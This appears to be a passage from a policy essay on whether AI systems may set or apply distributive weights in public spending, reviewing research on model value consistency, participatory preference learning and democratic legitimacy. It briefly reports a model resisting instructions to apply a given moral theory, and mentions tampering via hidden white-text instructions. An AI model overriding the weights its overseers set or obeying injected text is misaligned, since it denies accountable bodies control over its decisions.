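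Others soon reran the experiment, including Arctotherium, who used a similar method in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*. One critic reworded the question and found much smaller differences between nationalities and religions in GPT-4o's choices. Mazeika replied to criticism online that repeated runs gave nearly identical exchange rates. This shows that the original figures weren't random noise, but a biased question can also give the same answer every time. Mazeika also said that letting models reason before choosing brought the rates much closer to 1. An authority would probably let a model reason about a £30 million decision, so rates based on one-letter answers may be a poor guide to what the model would recommend.

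### The same choice in a news article or a school essay

*LLMs Contain Multitudes*, by Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), tests whether a model's values stay the same when its task changes. Mazeika and colleagues had already found that their results held when the questions were translated, reworded or preceded by unrelated text. In four versions of the prompt, Trhlik and colleagues told five models that they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and that they had to make the choice as part of that work. A fifth version mentioned no task. All the models could reason before answering.

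The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. Saving a life still ranked above receiving money, for example. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank between at least two tasks, and the exchange rates changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and 3.68 times in Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model tested. Results with no task were often unusual, so officials can't find a model's "real" values by asking a plain question.

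The exchange rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of 1.89. Suppose the authority in the £30 million case asked a model to price a QALY and its answers varied by that much, from £51,000 to £96,000, centred on the official £70,000. The drug would be worth from £51 million to £96 million. The cash payments are worth £67 million or £85 million, depending on η. Both values fall within the drug's range, so which programme came out ahead could depend on whether the model was drafting a press release or a briefing.

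The prices a model gives for different goods may be inconsistent with each other. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines whether one stable scale in dollars could reproduce the average of a model's numerical judgements, and concludes that it could not. An authority that asked a model to price health, income and concerts separately might get three figures that couldn't all come from the same set of values.

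Even consistent choices may not affect what a model does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models had coherent rankings. They then set writing tasks in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. Language-model judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. Telling the models to try hard raised the figure to 77%, so the judges could detect better work.

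This is good evidence that the models were not secretly pursuing the outcomes they ranked highly. It is less reassuring about advice, because an official who asks which programme to fund is asking for a choice, and the rankings do predict choices. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' advice on charitable donations followed their measured preferences.

### Whether a default counts as a policy

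A policy for dividing money should treat similar cases alike, regardless of how the form is worded or how long the answer can be. The models tested so far often fail to do this when the options are close. They are more consistent on questions that few people would argue about, such as whether to rank lives above cash or accept an exchange that benefits everyone. The evidence covers particular versions of particular models and the prompts that researchers gave them, which is far too narrow to support claims such as "AI is utilitarian" or "AI values some nationalities more".

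*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) notes that studies of kidney allocation have found people's answers to be diverse and unstable too. But officials in different offices are inconsistent in different ways, whereas a single model could repeat the same mistake in every office. Training a model on human judgements doesn't necessarily restore this variety. When Han and colleagues tried it with two models, one mostly learned to give the most common human answer.

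An authority can make a model more predictable by fixing the version, the prompt and the length of the answer. Its officials will then have chosen a rule for dividing resources, perhaps without noticing, because another prompt would have favoured other people. They could check how much the prompt matters by submitting 1,000 old applications twice, once in full and once as a summary. If 60 got a different decision the second time, the format alone would have changed the result for 6% of applicants. Passing this test wouldn't show that how a model weighs people's interests is acceptable, since a model that always valued one nationality's lives at ten times another's would also pass.

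## Learning the weights from the public

An authority could take the weights from the people its decisions affect, instead of accepting whatever weights a language model applies. In this method, which computer scientists call preference learning, people judge a series of example choices and software works out which weights fit their judgements. Even if officials no longer have to choose γ, the degree of priority for the worst-off, someone still has to decide whom to ask, what to show them and how to combine their answers.

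### A food charity whose models vote

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to carry surplus food from shops to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Its staff used to match each donation to a recipient by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues describe spending a year helping the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations build a matching system together.

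The project did not ask the people who ate the food. The researchers said these people rarely know where the food comes from and the charity had no contact details for them, so pantry and shelter employees spoke for them. Such gaps are easy to overlook. The official record of Allegheny County's child-abuse screening tool lists staff, agencies, advocacy groups and a judge among those consulted, but according to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), it omits what researchers had learned from affected families.

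Each participant in Pittsburgh answered 40 to 50 questions. A question described two possible recipients, which differed in driving time, number of clients, local poverty, income, access to fresh food and recent donations, and the participant chose which should get the food. The software gave each recipient a score,

score = β₁ × (driving time) + β₂ × (poverty rate) + …,

and assumed that people usually choose the higher score but make more mistakes when the scores are close. It then looked for the β values that made the participant's actual answers most likely. If a volunteer is equally likely to choose either of two recipients when one is ten minutes further away but has a poverty rate 20 points higher, the software treats ten minutes as worth 20 points.

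The researchers built 23 of these models. For each donation, every model ranks all possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with the Borda rule. With m recipients, first place earns m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and so on down to zero. Staff then see the 12 organisations with the most points and make the final choice.

In a simulation on 1,760 past donations, this method reduced the Gini coefficient, measured here from 0 to 100, from 68 to 42. The median donation went to an area with a poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%, and travelled 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. Random choice would have been more equal, at 32, but wouldn't have favoured poorer areas. These are good results, but the comparison was with busy staff who chose partly from memory, so a formula written by the staff alone might have done as well.

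Later writers have treated the project as a model. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests, but doesn't implement, the same voting rule for AI systems assembled from many people's contributions. The University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects* lists participatory work with an international food rescue organisation. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites the project as evidence that people trust a system more when they understand how it uses data, but warns that they tire of being consulted if it has no effect.

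### What a person's choices reveal

A survey could try to find γ for the £30 million case in the same way. Officials would offer people a choice between the drug for 500 patients and cash for some number of poor households, and vary the number of households. If each patient gains two units of well-being and each household gains 0.07, as before, someone who finds the two options equally good at about 14,300 households has a γ of 0, and someone who finds them equally good at 6,000 has a γ of about 2.

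But the second person may believe that £3,000 does a poor household more good than those figures imply. If she puts the gain at 0.12 units, the same answer implies a γ of only about 0.7. Her choices between this drug and this payment fit both explanations, but the two would lead to different decisions about, say, a treatment for a disease that mainly affects the poor. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask her how much good she thinks the money does, as well as which programme she prefers.

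A person's answers may also depend on the form of the question. The Pittsburgh participants could write their own scoring rules as well as compare pairs. One of the charity's managers thought of daily operations and gave priority to driving time when she compared pairs, but gave priority to poverty and income when she wrote rules. She chose the model based on her comparisons because she thought it more practical. Another participant chose his written rules, although they predicted only 76% of his later answers and the model based on his comparisons predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles instead of case-by-case reactions.

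The usual reply is that people should see what their answers imply and be able to revise them. This helped one volunteer, who noticed that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't matter. It helps less with the manager, because both of her models reflected something she believed. A larger sample wouldn't help either. If the format pushes most people's answers in the same direction, asking more people only makes the result look more certain.

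A more cautious option is to use learned weights only for small decisions. Das mentions work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues (2020) on kidney exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors aren't a match for them swap donors. The researchers learned priorities between patients from people's choices, but their system uses these priorities only to choose between sets of exchanges that would treat the same number of patients.

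### Combining people who disagree

Suppose three residents take the survey, and their answers imply values of γ of 0, 0.5 and 4. The cash payments overtake the drug at about 0.8, so the mean of 1.5 favours the payments, while the median of 0.5 favours the drug. Whoever chooses between the mean and the median therefore decides where the £30 million goes.

Voting has similar problems. Suppose three of five residents rank the drug first, the cash second and the concerts third, while the other two rank the cash first, the concerts second and the drug third. Under the Borda rule, the cash wins by 7 points to the drug's 6. If officials drop the concerts from the list, the drug wins by 3 to 2. Nobody ranked the concerts first, yet including them changes the winner. (Arrow's theorem implies that any voting rule based only on rankings has some defect.)

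The Pittsburgh participants also had to decide whose vote should count more. Nearly all thought the charity's staff should have the most influence because they understood the whole operation. The final shares were 46% for staff, 24% for recipient organisations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. Since there were three staff models and eight from recipient organisations, one employee's vote counted about as much as the votes of five recipient organisations.

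Elections also need rules about who votes and how to count. An authority could set and publish its rules before anyone knows which programme those rules favour. Even then, it can't claim that the public chose the weights and officials only wrote them down. In Pittsburgh, staff who were to have nearly half the votes also helped decide how the votes would be divided.

### A redistribution rule trained on votes

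Designers can also ask people which results they like, without asking about weights. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) did this with an online investment game in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, a project led by the AI company DeepMind. In each of ten rounds, four players received coins and chose how many to put into a shared fund. One player received ten coins a round, and the others between two and ten each. The fund grew by 60%, and a "referee" divided it among the players.

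The researchers first trained neural networks on records of real games to imitate how people contributed and voted. They then trained an AI referee to win as many of these simulated votes as possible. Finally, real players tried the AI referee and a rival, and voted on which to keep for a paid final game.

| Rival rule for dividing the fund | Vote for the AI referee |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
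| In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |

The AI referee's rule resembled the last of these, so a poor player who put in both her coins did well. But it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of what they had. The AI referee also won 63.3% of the vote against human referees who had trained for about an hour and were paid for each vote they won. It had no clear lead over its closest rival, though, when starting incomes were most unequal.

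Players may well have been right to want free riders penalised, but the £30 million case involves no joint investment to reward. Patients aged 75 and households living on £12,000 may have little to contribute, and a rule popular in the game would give them very little.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained to win votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense. In the game, the rich player had some protection, because they could stop contributing. A second AI referee, trained on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings, gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing and everyone lost out. When real players compared the two referees, 57.2% preferred the original. The 500 patients have no such power, because nobody else becomes poorer if they refuse to cooperate. If each patient, household and concert-goer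 had one vote and used it selfishly, the concerts would win with about 97% of the vote.

The researchers suggest adding protection for minorities to the system's objective, much as a constitution limits what a majority can do. That would help, but somebody has to choose the protection before the vote, and deciding how much the majority should give up for it is another distributive trade-off. They also say that their results don't support letting AI systems make policy without human intervention. In a later project, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, Koster and others trained a similar system to maximise the players' total return instead of their votes. It produced a larger surplus and shared it more equally, but the researchers had chosen that objective themselves.

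### Choosing behind a veil

Selfish voting would be less of a problem if voters didn't know which group they belonged to. John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. Laura Weidinger and colleagues tested a simple version in five studies with about 2,500 people, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023).

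In one version, participants gathered wood alongside three computer-controlled players. Some players had fields full of trees and others had fields with few. An AI assistant could follow one of two principles, helping mainly in the dense fields, where it would add most to the total harvest, or helping the players with the poorest fields. Participants who didn't know which field would be theirs chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did. They were also more likely to give fairness as their reason, and to keep to their choice after learning their position.

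The researchers found that neither political views nor attitudes to risk adequately explained the difference. The finding about risk matters because people's choices behind a veil of ignorance could otherwise reflect how much they fear ending up at the bottom. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 10,500 patients and poor people would expect to gain more from the drug than from the cash, because the drug's total benefit is larger. If she chose the cash anyway, her reason could be caution or fairness, but only fairness would be a reason to give the worst-off priority when nobody is taking a gamble.

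The veil changes people's answers, so an authority has to decide whether to give more weight to answers given behind it. A good argument for doing so is that these answers exclude self-interest, but that argument depends on a theory of justice, and people who reject the theory have no reason to accept the result as the public's view. The experiment also offered only two principles and had small stakes. Google DeepMind later moved towards written agreement with its "Habermas Machine" (2024), which drafts statements from participants' opinions and criticisms. Participants often preferred these to statements by human mediators.

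### Software representatives and simulated citizens

Deliberation takes time, so some researchers want to give each person an AI agent that deliberates for them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model interviews each person and then argues on that person's behalf with other people's agents. At first the agents wrote general policy statements, but the simulated people they represented were satisfied almost immediately. The researchers therefore asked the agents to divide a budget between four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another.

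They ran 5,947 of these discussions with simulated people. The final budget came closer to a person's preference if her agent wrote longer messages, was less cooperative, stated its preferences in numbers or spoke later. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the other four models tested, and Mistral Large had less. A patient who told her agent to be brief and polite could therefore lose money to a concert-goer whose agent was long-winded and stubborn. Designers could require everyone to use the same model and message length, but speaking order would still matter.

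In a further experiment, 746 real people tried three methods. Most preferred to join the discussion themselves, and the least popular method was giving their views to a single AI model, which then wrote the budget. Being represented in the discussion by an AI agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between those two methods and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. But the other four members of every discussion were AI agents, so the experiment didn't test how AI representatives compare with a meeting between people.

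The simulated people came from life stories that a language model wrote to match the American population. Anthis and colleagues don't claim that they accurately forecast human behaviour, and they cite research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's own. They recommend using agents to amplify what people say, not to replace people. An authority that surveyed only simulated residents would save money, but the answers would largely be the language model's own.

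### A guarantee for an AI government

Even with agreed weights, a system might act on them badly. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, set out conditions under which it provably wouldn't. They score each state of society with

W = ((u₁^q + u₂^q + … + uₙ^q) ÷ n)^(1/q),

where u₁ is the first person's reported well-being. If q is 1, W is the average. Lower values of q give more weight to the worse-off, and the formula ranks outcomes exactly as the Atkinson formula does with γ = 1 − q. An "aligned" system is one whose actions maximise the expected total of W over time, with later periods counting for less.

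Their theorem says that if a system can predict the effects of its actions accurately enough, then a method of choosing actions exists that will, with any probability short of certainty that the designers choose, come within a chosen margin of the best achievable total. (A second result removes the probability.) The method looks ahead through samples of possible futures and asks a sample of people to rate them. The prediction error must satisfy

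error < m² × (1 − d)⁴ ÷ 8,

where m is the margin as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst possible totals, and d is how much each period counts relative to the one before. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between predicted and true probabilities, and the limit applies to every action in every situation.

With a margin of 10% and a d of 0.95, the limit is about 8 billionths, so no predicted probability could be wrong by more than about 0.006 percentage points. No economic forecast is nearly that accurate. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a less accurate model might still work, but without the guarantee. Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that such a system could be a primary tool for social decisions.

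They therefore offer a weaker guarantee. A filter can restrict any AI system to actions that very probably keep a tolerable future achievable. If the predictions are poor, few actions pass the filter, and the system may refuse to act. Refusing could be sensible for a risky reform, but in the £30 million case it loses the money.

The theorem also assumes that people can judge whole future states of society and that their preferences never change. Its assumptions about comparing people matter even more here. If reports only show how each person ranks the outcomes, Arrow's theorem rules out every acceptable formula. If a one-unit gain means the same for everyone but levels can't be compared, the sum is the only acceptable formula. Setting q below 1, which gives limited priority to the worst-off, requires a scale with a meaningful zero, as the Atkinson formula does, and a survey that asks people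 to rate their lives from 0 to 10 doesn't provide one.

The theorem excludes maximin, the rule that counts only the worst-off person, because a sample may miss her. If the system asks 1,000 people out of a million, it will miss any particular person 99.9% of the time. For the other rules, the guarantee holds only after somebody has chosen q.

### Reasons to accept the result

Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that better data won't solve the underlying problem. They consider three ways of giving an AI system values: crowdsourcing, which collects many people's moral judgements; reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare answers and developers train the model towards the ones the raters prefer; and constitutional AI, in which developers write down principles and train the model to follow them. Schuster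 and Kilov think that people who reasonably disagree with a controversial output need a reason either to think it correct (an epistemic reason) or to go along with it even if it is wrong (a political reason). In their view, none of the three methods supplies either.

One epistemic reply is that large groups often judge better than individuals, as when they guess an object's weight or forecast an election, because errors in different directions tend to cancel out. It is much less clear that a majority is more likely to be right about γ, because nobody can check the answer and people may share the same bias. A resident who has thought carefully about priority for the worst-off learns from the survey that others disagree with her, but not their reasons.

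The Pittsburgh project offers some support for a reply on the political side. One volunteer was troubled that the charity's staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, the factors she considered most important. Her trust in the charity fell, but she still called the system fair because everyone had helped to build it. However, she had taken part, had seen the other groups' models and knew that a person would make the final decision. The raters who train a commercial language model don't represent a benefit claimant in this way, and the claimant can't find out how they answered. Schuster and Kilov's objection is therefore strongest against general-purpose models and weaker against a small project with known members, although even in Pittsburgh the people who ate the food had no vote. The volunteer's view that the system was fair also doesn't prove that she had good reason to accept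 it.

### Citizens' assemblies and health panels

A citizens' assembly gives dissenters more options. Its members are chosen at random, hear from experts, argue with each other and write proposals. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, contrasts this with many online platforms, which in his view offer only improved surveys. A survey respondent can only choose the drug or the cash, while an assembly member can ask why the money can't be split, or propose selling concert tickets. Assembly members also have to give reasons, which outsiders can read and criticise.

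Assemblies are slow, and a few dozen or a few hundred people can't consider 50,000 housing applications. Confident speakers or the choice of experts can also sway their members. Assemblies suit decisions about budgets and rules, and an AI system could then apply the rules to individual cases. Reber sees a role for language models in translating, summarising and moderating, but notes that researchers have only begun to evaluate citizen participation of this kind.

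Health services tried public panels long before they had language models. In 2002 NICE set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public to advise on the values behind its decisions. In 2006 most members supported a "rule of rescue", under which the NHS would sometimes pay more than usual to save an identifiable person in immediate danger. NICE declined to adopt the rule but gave the council a reason it could dispute, explaining in its 2008 guidance on social value judgements that other patients might then go without care.

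Oregon came closer to learning weights from the public. Around 1990, the state wanted to cover more poor people under Medicaid by paying for fewer treatments. A commission surveyed about 1,000 residents by telephone on how bad various symptoms and disabilities would be, then combined their answers with medical and cost data to rank treatments. David Hadorn reported in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991) that the first list ranked capping teeth above removing an inflamed appendix. Hardly anyone would have endorsed the ranking that the formula produced, though each survey answer may have been sensible.

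The commissioners largely abandoned the formula and reordered the list, using values that residents had expressed at public meetings as well as their own judgement. The revised list of 1991 had 709 entries, and elected legislators decided how many to fund, voting for the first 587. In 1992 the federal government refused to approve the plan, partly because the survey answers might reflect prejudice about life with a disability, and the state had to revise the plan before it could begin in 1994.

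## Whether the authority to settle the trade-off can be delegated

Oregon left the final decision to elected legislators. A government that found this slow might give the decision to an AI system instead. Few people would mind if the system only did the arithmetic, but many would object to it deciding for itself how much an old patient's extra year should count against a poor family's income, even if they couldn't fault its answer.

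### An argument against delegation

Their objection amounts to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reasonable people disagree about how much weight to give to different people's gains.
2. When they disagree in this way, a binding decision is legitimate only if it comes from a procedure that treats them as equals and that they can hold to account.
3. An AI system's judgment is not such a procedure.
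4. So an AI system may not settle the weights.

A decision is legitimate in this sense if the people it binds have reason to accept it even when they think it is wrong. Someone who voted against a tax usually still has reason to pay it. The conclusion could therefore be true even if the system would choose better weights than a parliament, and it still allows the system to advise.

The argument's premise is that people can reasonably disagree about γ, the degree of priority for the worst-off. This requires only that informed and fair-minded people go on disagreeing, and philosophers who have spent their careers on the subject still do. The premise would hold even if γ had a correct value that a clever enough system could discover, and everyone who preferred another value were mistaken, because residents told that the correct value was 1.3 would have no way to check it.

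The disagreement has limits, though, since nobody defends buying a drug for 500 patients if the same money would buy it for 550. An authority that had agreed on a γ between 0 and 2 could also let a system rule out the concerts without a further vote. The argument applies to the remaining choice, between the drug and the cash.

### Good results without a vote

An equal say can matter even if a machine could produce better policies, because people value democracy for more than the quality of its policies. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali 2024) lists six things that people value in democracy. It affirms that citizens are equals, lets them authorise and control those who act for them, and gives them a chance to take part in public life. It also helps opponents live with decisions they dislike, can change people's minds, and draws on what many different people know.

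*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel 2026) explains two sources of legitimacy that political scientists distinguish. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' control over the people in power, and output legitimacy comes from solving citizens' problems. Scholars developed the idea of output legitimacy for the European Union, whose institutions answer to voters only partly and indirectly but have created a common market. If output legitimacy were enough, a machine with a good record of solving citizens' problems could govern legitimately.

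*A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) defends giving AI the power to choose policies in some areas. Sætra argues that a society should adopt the policies that do best by its own basic values, and he supposes that AI will be better than people at finding them in those areas. He imagines a "magical decision box" that nobody understands but that has beaten human experts in every test.

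He then considers five objections: people need political activity to live well, they will reject a government they take no part in, machines lack morality, nobody can follow their reasoning, and nobody is accountable for their decisions. He replies that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow, and that they can also judge a system by its results. He adds that a council of people could supervise the system and be accountable for its decisions.

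Sætra doesn't claim that AI could do this job at the time of writing, and he treats his case as void until it can. More importantly here, he requires that people decide society's goals. Under this condition, an AI system couldn't choose γ if γ is one of those goals, so his defence conflicts with the argument only if the weights count as technical means. In an episode of the podcast Pondering AI, *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he advised against going "all out" for technocracy.

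A win shows that a chess program played better than its opponent, but the box's results wouldn't show whether its weights were right. If the box chose the drug, the patients would gain their two QALYs each, and if it chose the cash, the households would get their £3,000. Either result would look like a success, and no later evidence could show which was better.

The same difficulty arises in one of Sætra's more modest examples, in which AI adjusts traffic lights and speed limits to keep traffic moving while minimising casualties. If a higher limit saved 100,000 drivers two minutes a day and caused one more death a year, the system would have to weigh about 1.2 million hours against a life. It couldn't work out how to do that from traffic data.

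In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman imagines a machine, the "algocrat", that would read everything people have digitised and govern by its own judgment about justice. He tests it against three defences of democracy. If democracy matters only for its results, and the algocrat's are better, people would be morally obliged to install it. If democracy matters because unequal power makes some people inferior to others, the algocrat might still be acceptable, since it would not live among people or claim privileges. The third defence is that people want to see their laws as their own work. Lechterman isn't sure how much that should count, because many people might give it up for a large reduction in injustice.

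He seems to concede too much about equality. In practice, staff at a company or ministry would choose the system's training and updates. Sætra acknowledges that putting AI in power partly means putting its makers in power, and Engel points out that private firms, nearly all in the United States or China, own the leading models. Citizens under such a system would have less power than the people who maintained it. The algocrat could avoid this inequality only if nobody controlled it, in which case nobody could correct it.

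The claim that good results justify an algocrat's power is also incomplete, because people must agree on the weights before they can agree that the algocrat is doing well. If it chose the cash, someone who sets γ at 0 would count that as a loss of 300 units of well-being, while someone who sets γ at 2 would praise the choice. Good results can justify power when people want the same thing, such as bridges that stay up, but not when they disagree about which results are good.

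Engel describes an experiment that seems to support the other side. Participants did tedious work for pay and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to one or more of ten organisations. The selection was random by default, but participants could pay a little to have votes influence it. They paid more, and evaded less tax, when their own vote had more influence, which looks like a desire for a say. But most participants also expected, correctly, that other people would choose recipients they themselves found acceptable. The researchers concluded that participants wanted a vote mainly to send the money where they wanted it to go.

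This is good evidence that people care about outcomes as well as procedures. It is weaker evidence about machines, because the alternative to voting was chance rather than a skilled decision maker. Participants who expected to agree with the majority also had a reason to like voting, since it would probably give them the outcome they wanted. The 500 patients in the £30 million case might like voting less if they expected to be outvoted.

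Existing democracies fall short of the standard too. Rich groups have more influence than poor ones, and the latest change to NICE's threshold resulted from a trade deal. A fair comparison would be between an AI system and parliaments as they are. Voters can still remove a government that made a bad deal, and its successor can make a different one. But majorities can mistreat a minority that always loses, which is why Lazar and Manuali want constitutional limits on majority rule.

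### What the losing side can check

Suppose a council votes 30 to 21 to fund the cash payments. A patient who wanted the drug knows how the decision was made, because each councillor had one vote and anyone could count the votes. She can also campaign against the 30 at the next election. Now suppose a language model instead processes statements from every resident and selects the cash payments.

Lazar and Manuali think a procedure for settling conflicts should be fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable. A majority vote can meet these requirements, but they doubt a language model ever will. The model might have chosen the drug if its random settings had been different. Someone might also have tampered with it, for example by hiding an instruction in white text on a white page, as Engel describes. The patient couldn't rule out either possibility, so she would have little reason to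 accept the result.

Their complaints about accuracy may be more out of date, because they reviewed work from about 2023 and 2024, when models often distorted long documents. In one test, models summarising public comments sent to an American agency changed their meaning in small but significant ways. Models also tended to miss rare but important points. If 10,000 people answered a consultation about the £30 million and 12 of them warned of a danger nobody else had noticed, the summary might omit it. Newer models may summarise better, but an accurate summary still wouldn't give the losing side a reason to accept the model's verdict.

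Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari reach a related conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Legitimacy* (2022). On the theory they use, an official's decision is legitimate only if it serves the lawmakers' ends, rests on reasons that fit those ends, and makes those reasons accessible to the public. A trained model's output does not meet these conditions by itself, because it comes from statistical operations that are hard to inspect. Beckman and his colleagues accept that some uses are less risky than others, and that an institution around the model could supply the missing reasons.

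Reuben Binns, in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), goes further and argues that officials should be able to justify a system's outputs by standards that all reasonable people could accept. This requirement would rule out a system that gave less money to members of one religion, but it wouldn't settle whether γ should be 0.5 or 1, because a reasonable person could defend either figure. Public reason can therefore narrow the range of acceptable weights, but people still need a fair way to choose among those that remain.

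Defenders of AI can reply that the system needn't judge anything. The council could vote to set γ at 1 and have software apply it. Dividing each programme's total gain by its recipients' lifetime well-being, as before, gives 1,000 ÷ 70, or about 14.3, for the drug and 700 ÷ 45, or about 15.6, for the cash, so the software would favour the cash. A patient could check the arithmetic, and if she disagreed with the choice of γ, she would know which councillors to hold responsible.

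This reply is correct, and the argument against delegation never ruled out such a system. But the system has to follow its instructions for this to work. Engel and two colleagues gave four language models three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, including one set in a hospital. In the hospital case, Claude was very reluctant to sacrifice the one patient, while the other three models were willing. The researchers then told the models which moral theory to apply. Gemini responded well and Mistral somewhat, but Llama hardly changed, and Claude resisted instructions to reason as a utilitarian.

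A council that told a language model to apply a γ of 1 therefore couldn't assume that the model would do so. Later versions may follow such instructions more closely, but an ordinary program would be safer for this task because it contains only the formula.

### Voters choose the aims and experts the means

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano defends a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims while experts and officials work out how to achieve them. This is attractive because few voters have time to read drug trials, and it resembles the condition that Sætra sets for his technocracy. *Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon, 2025) reports a similar view from the political scientists Pascal König and Georg Wenzelburger. They think algorithms need clear, stable objectives and situations regular enough to learn from. The routine work of carrying out an agreed policy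 often meets these conditions, but disputes about abortion don't.

But an aim leaves other questions open. If voters set γ at 1 and decided nothing else, the software would still need a definition of lifetime well-being, a number of years to look ahead and a rule on whether to count people who moved to the area last week. When the designers of the British liver scheme set its five-year limit, they were choosing a means, but they also changed whom the scheme favoured.

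König and Wenzelburger recognise this problem. According to Rymon, they see turning a policy into measures as a political contest, because whoever defines the measures can tilt the result. Sætra also accepts that technical questions are political. Longer instructions would leave fewer gaps, but no legislature can foresee every case. Human officials also often fill gaps without noticing. But a careful official might ask the minister, whereas a program will use whatever value is in its code unless somebody has designed it to stop.

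Designers could have the system calculate the result under every permitted reading of its instructions and act only if they all led to the same choice. With γ at 1, the cash ranks above the drug whether the zero point for well-being stays where it is or moves up by 30 units, so nobody needs to settle where the zero point belongs. But if "worst-off" could mean the people in the worst health now instead of those with the worst lives overall, the drug might rank higher under that reading. The system would then have to ask the council which meaning it intended.

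People would still have to list the possible readings, and they would miss some. They would also have to keep the list short enough that the system didn't refer every decision back to them. Even so, the council would learn about some choices that it would otherwise have left to a programmer.

### NICE, central banks and machines

Democracies already let unelected people make distributive decisions. When the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee raises interest rates, many people with mortgages pay more, savers earn more and some workers may lose their jobs. NICE's committees decide which patients will get a new drug. If these decisions are legitimate, it isn't obvious why a machine's couldn't be.

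These bodies have this authority partly because it can be traced back to voters. Under German constitutional law, as Engel describes it, parliament must have authorised the decision, and the person who makes it must hold office through an appointment that ultimately depends on parliament. A statute could meet the first requirement for an AI system, but it is less clear that buying software would count as appointing an official. German law sometimes lets private bodies exercise public powers, but only with an explicit justification, such as superior expertise.

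British law may be a weaker barrier to delegation. Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, argues that a legal principle from the 1940s now permits a great deal of delegation and will not work well for algorithms. The principle was supposed to make public decision makers keep their own discretion, so that somebody remained politically accountable.

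The table compares the two public bodies with two ways of using AI.

| | NICE | Bank of England committee | Software applying a published formula | Language model using its own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Law, and a threshold that ministers now control | Law, and an inflation target from the Chancellor | Weights that an elected body adopts | A general instruction |
| Reasons | Published guidance | Published minutes and votes | The calculation | An explanation that may not match the real cause |
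| Challenge | Appeal panel and courts | Questions from MPs | Checking the data and sums | Asking again, perhaps with a different result |
| Recall | Parliament can change its powers | Parliament can change its powers | The elected body can change the weights | The authority can stop using it |

The Bank of England's mandate is much narrower than the power to settle a trade-off between health and poverty. The Chancellor sets the target, currently 2% inflation, and the governor must write a public letter if inflation misses it by more than one percentage point. Anyone can tell whether the Bank has hit the target. An AI system told to spend £30 million as well as possible would have no such target. The comparison with central banks therefore supports letting software apply a weight that politicians have chosen, but does little to support letting it choose the weight.

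NICE is a harder case, because for most of its history it chose its own threshold. A defender of this arrangement could say that ministers accepted the threshold by leaving it in place, since they knew about it and could have changed it. That is weak approval for a figure that affects thousands of patients. NICE's history shows that democracies sometimes tolerate an expert body setting such a weight, but not that they should delegate the next one.

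*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) applies lessons from American law on delegation to AI. Congress must give an agency a principle to follow, and it must be especially clear when it delegates a very important question. Agencies must also consult the public and give reasons. Caputo suggests that an AI system could research and propose a technical safety threshold under clear guidance, while an accountable person decides whether to accept it. He is writing about the regulation of AI, but a council could use the same arrangement for a drug budget.

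### Daniels and Sabin's four conditions

In the 1990s, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a test for bodies that ration health care. They thought people would go on disagreeing about the right principles, so they asked what kind of process could make limits on care acceptable to patients who lose out. They called their answer "accountability for reasonableness", and NICE has drawn on it. Its four conditions are publicity, relevance, revision and appeals, and regulation.

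Publicity requires that people can find out what a body decided and why. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that NICE had to give a drug company a working copy of the spreadsheet model behind a decision on an Alzheimer's drug, because the company couldn't test a read-only copy properly. An authority could give every resident a working copy of its allocation formula. Publicity is much harder for a language model, because a patient can't use a file of several billion numbers to challenge a decision. Sætra argues that a system is still transparent if people struggle to understand it, as long as nothing about it is secret.

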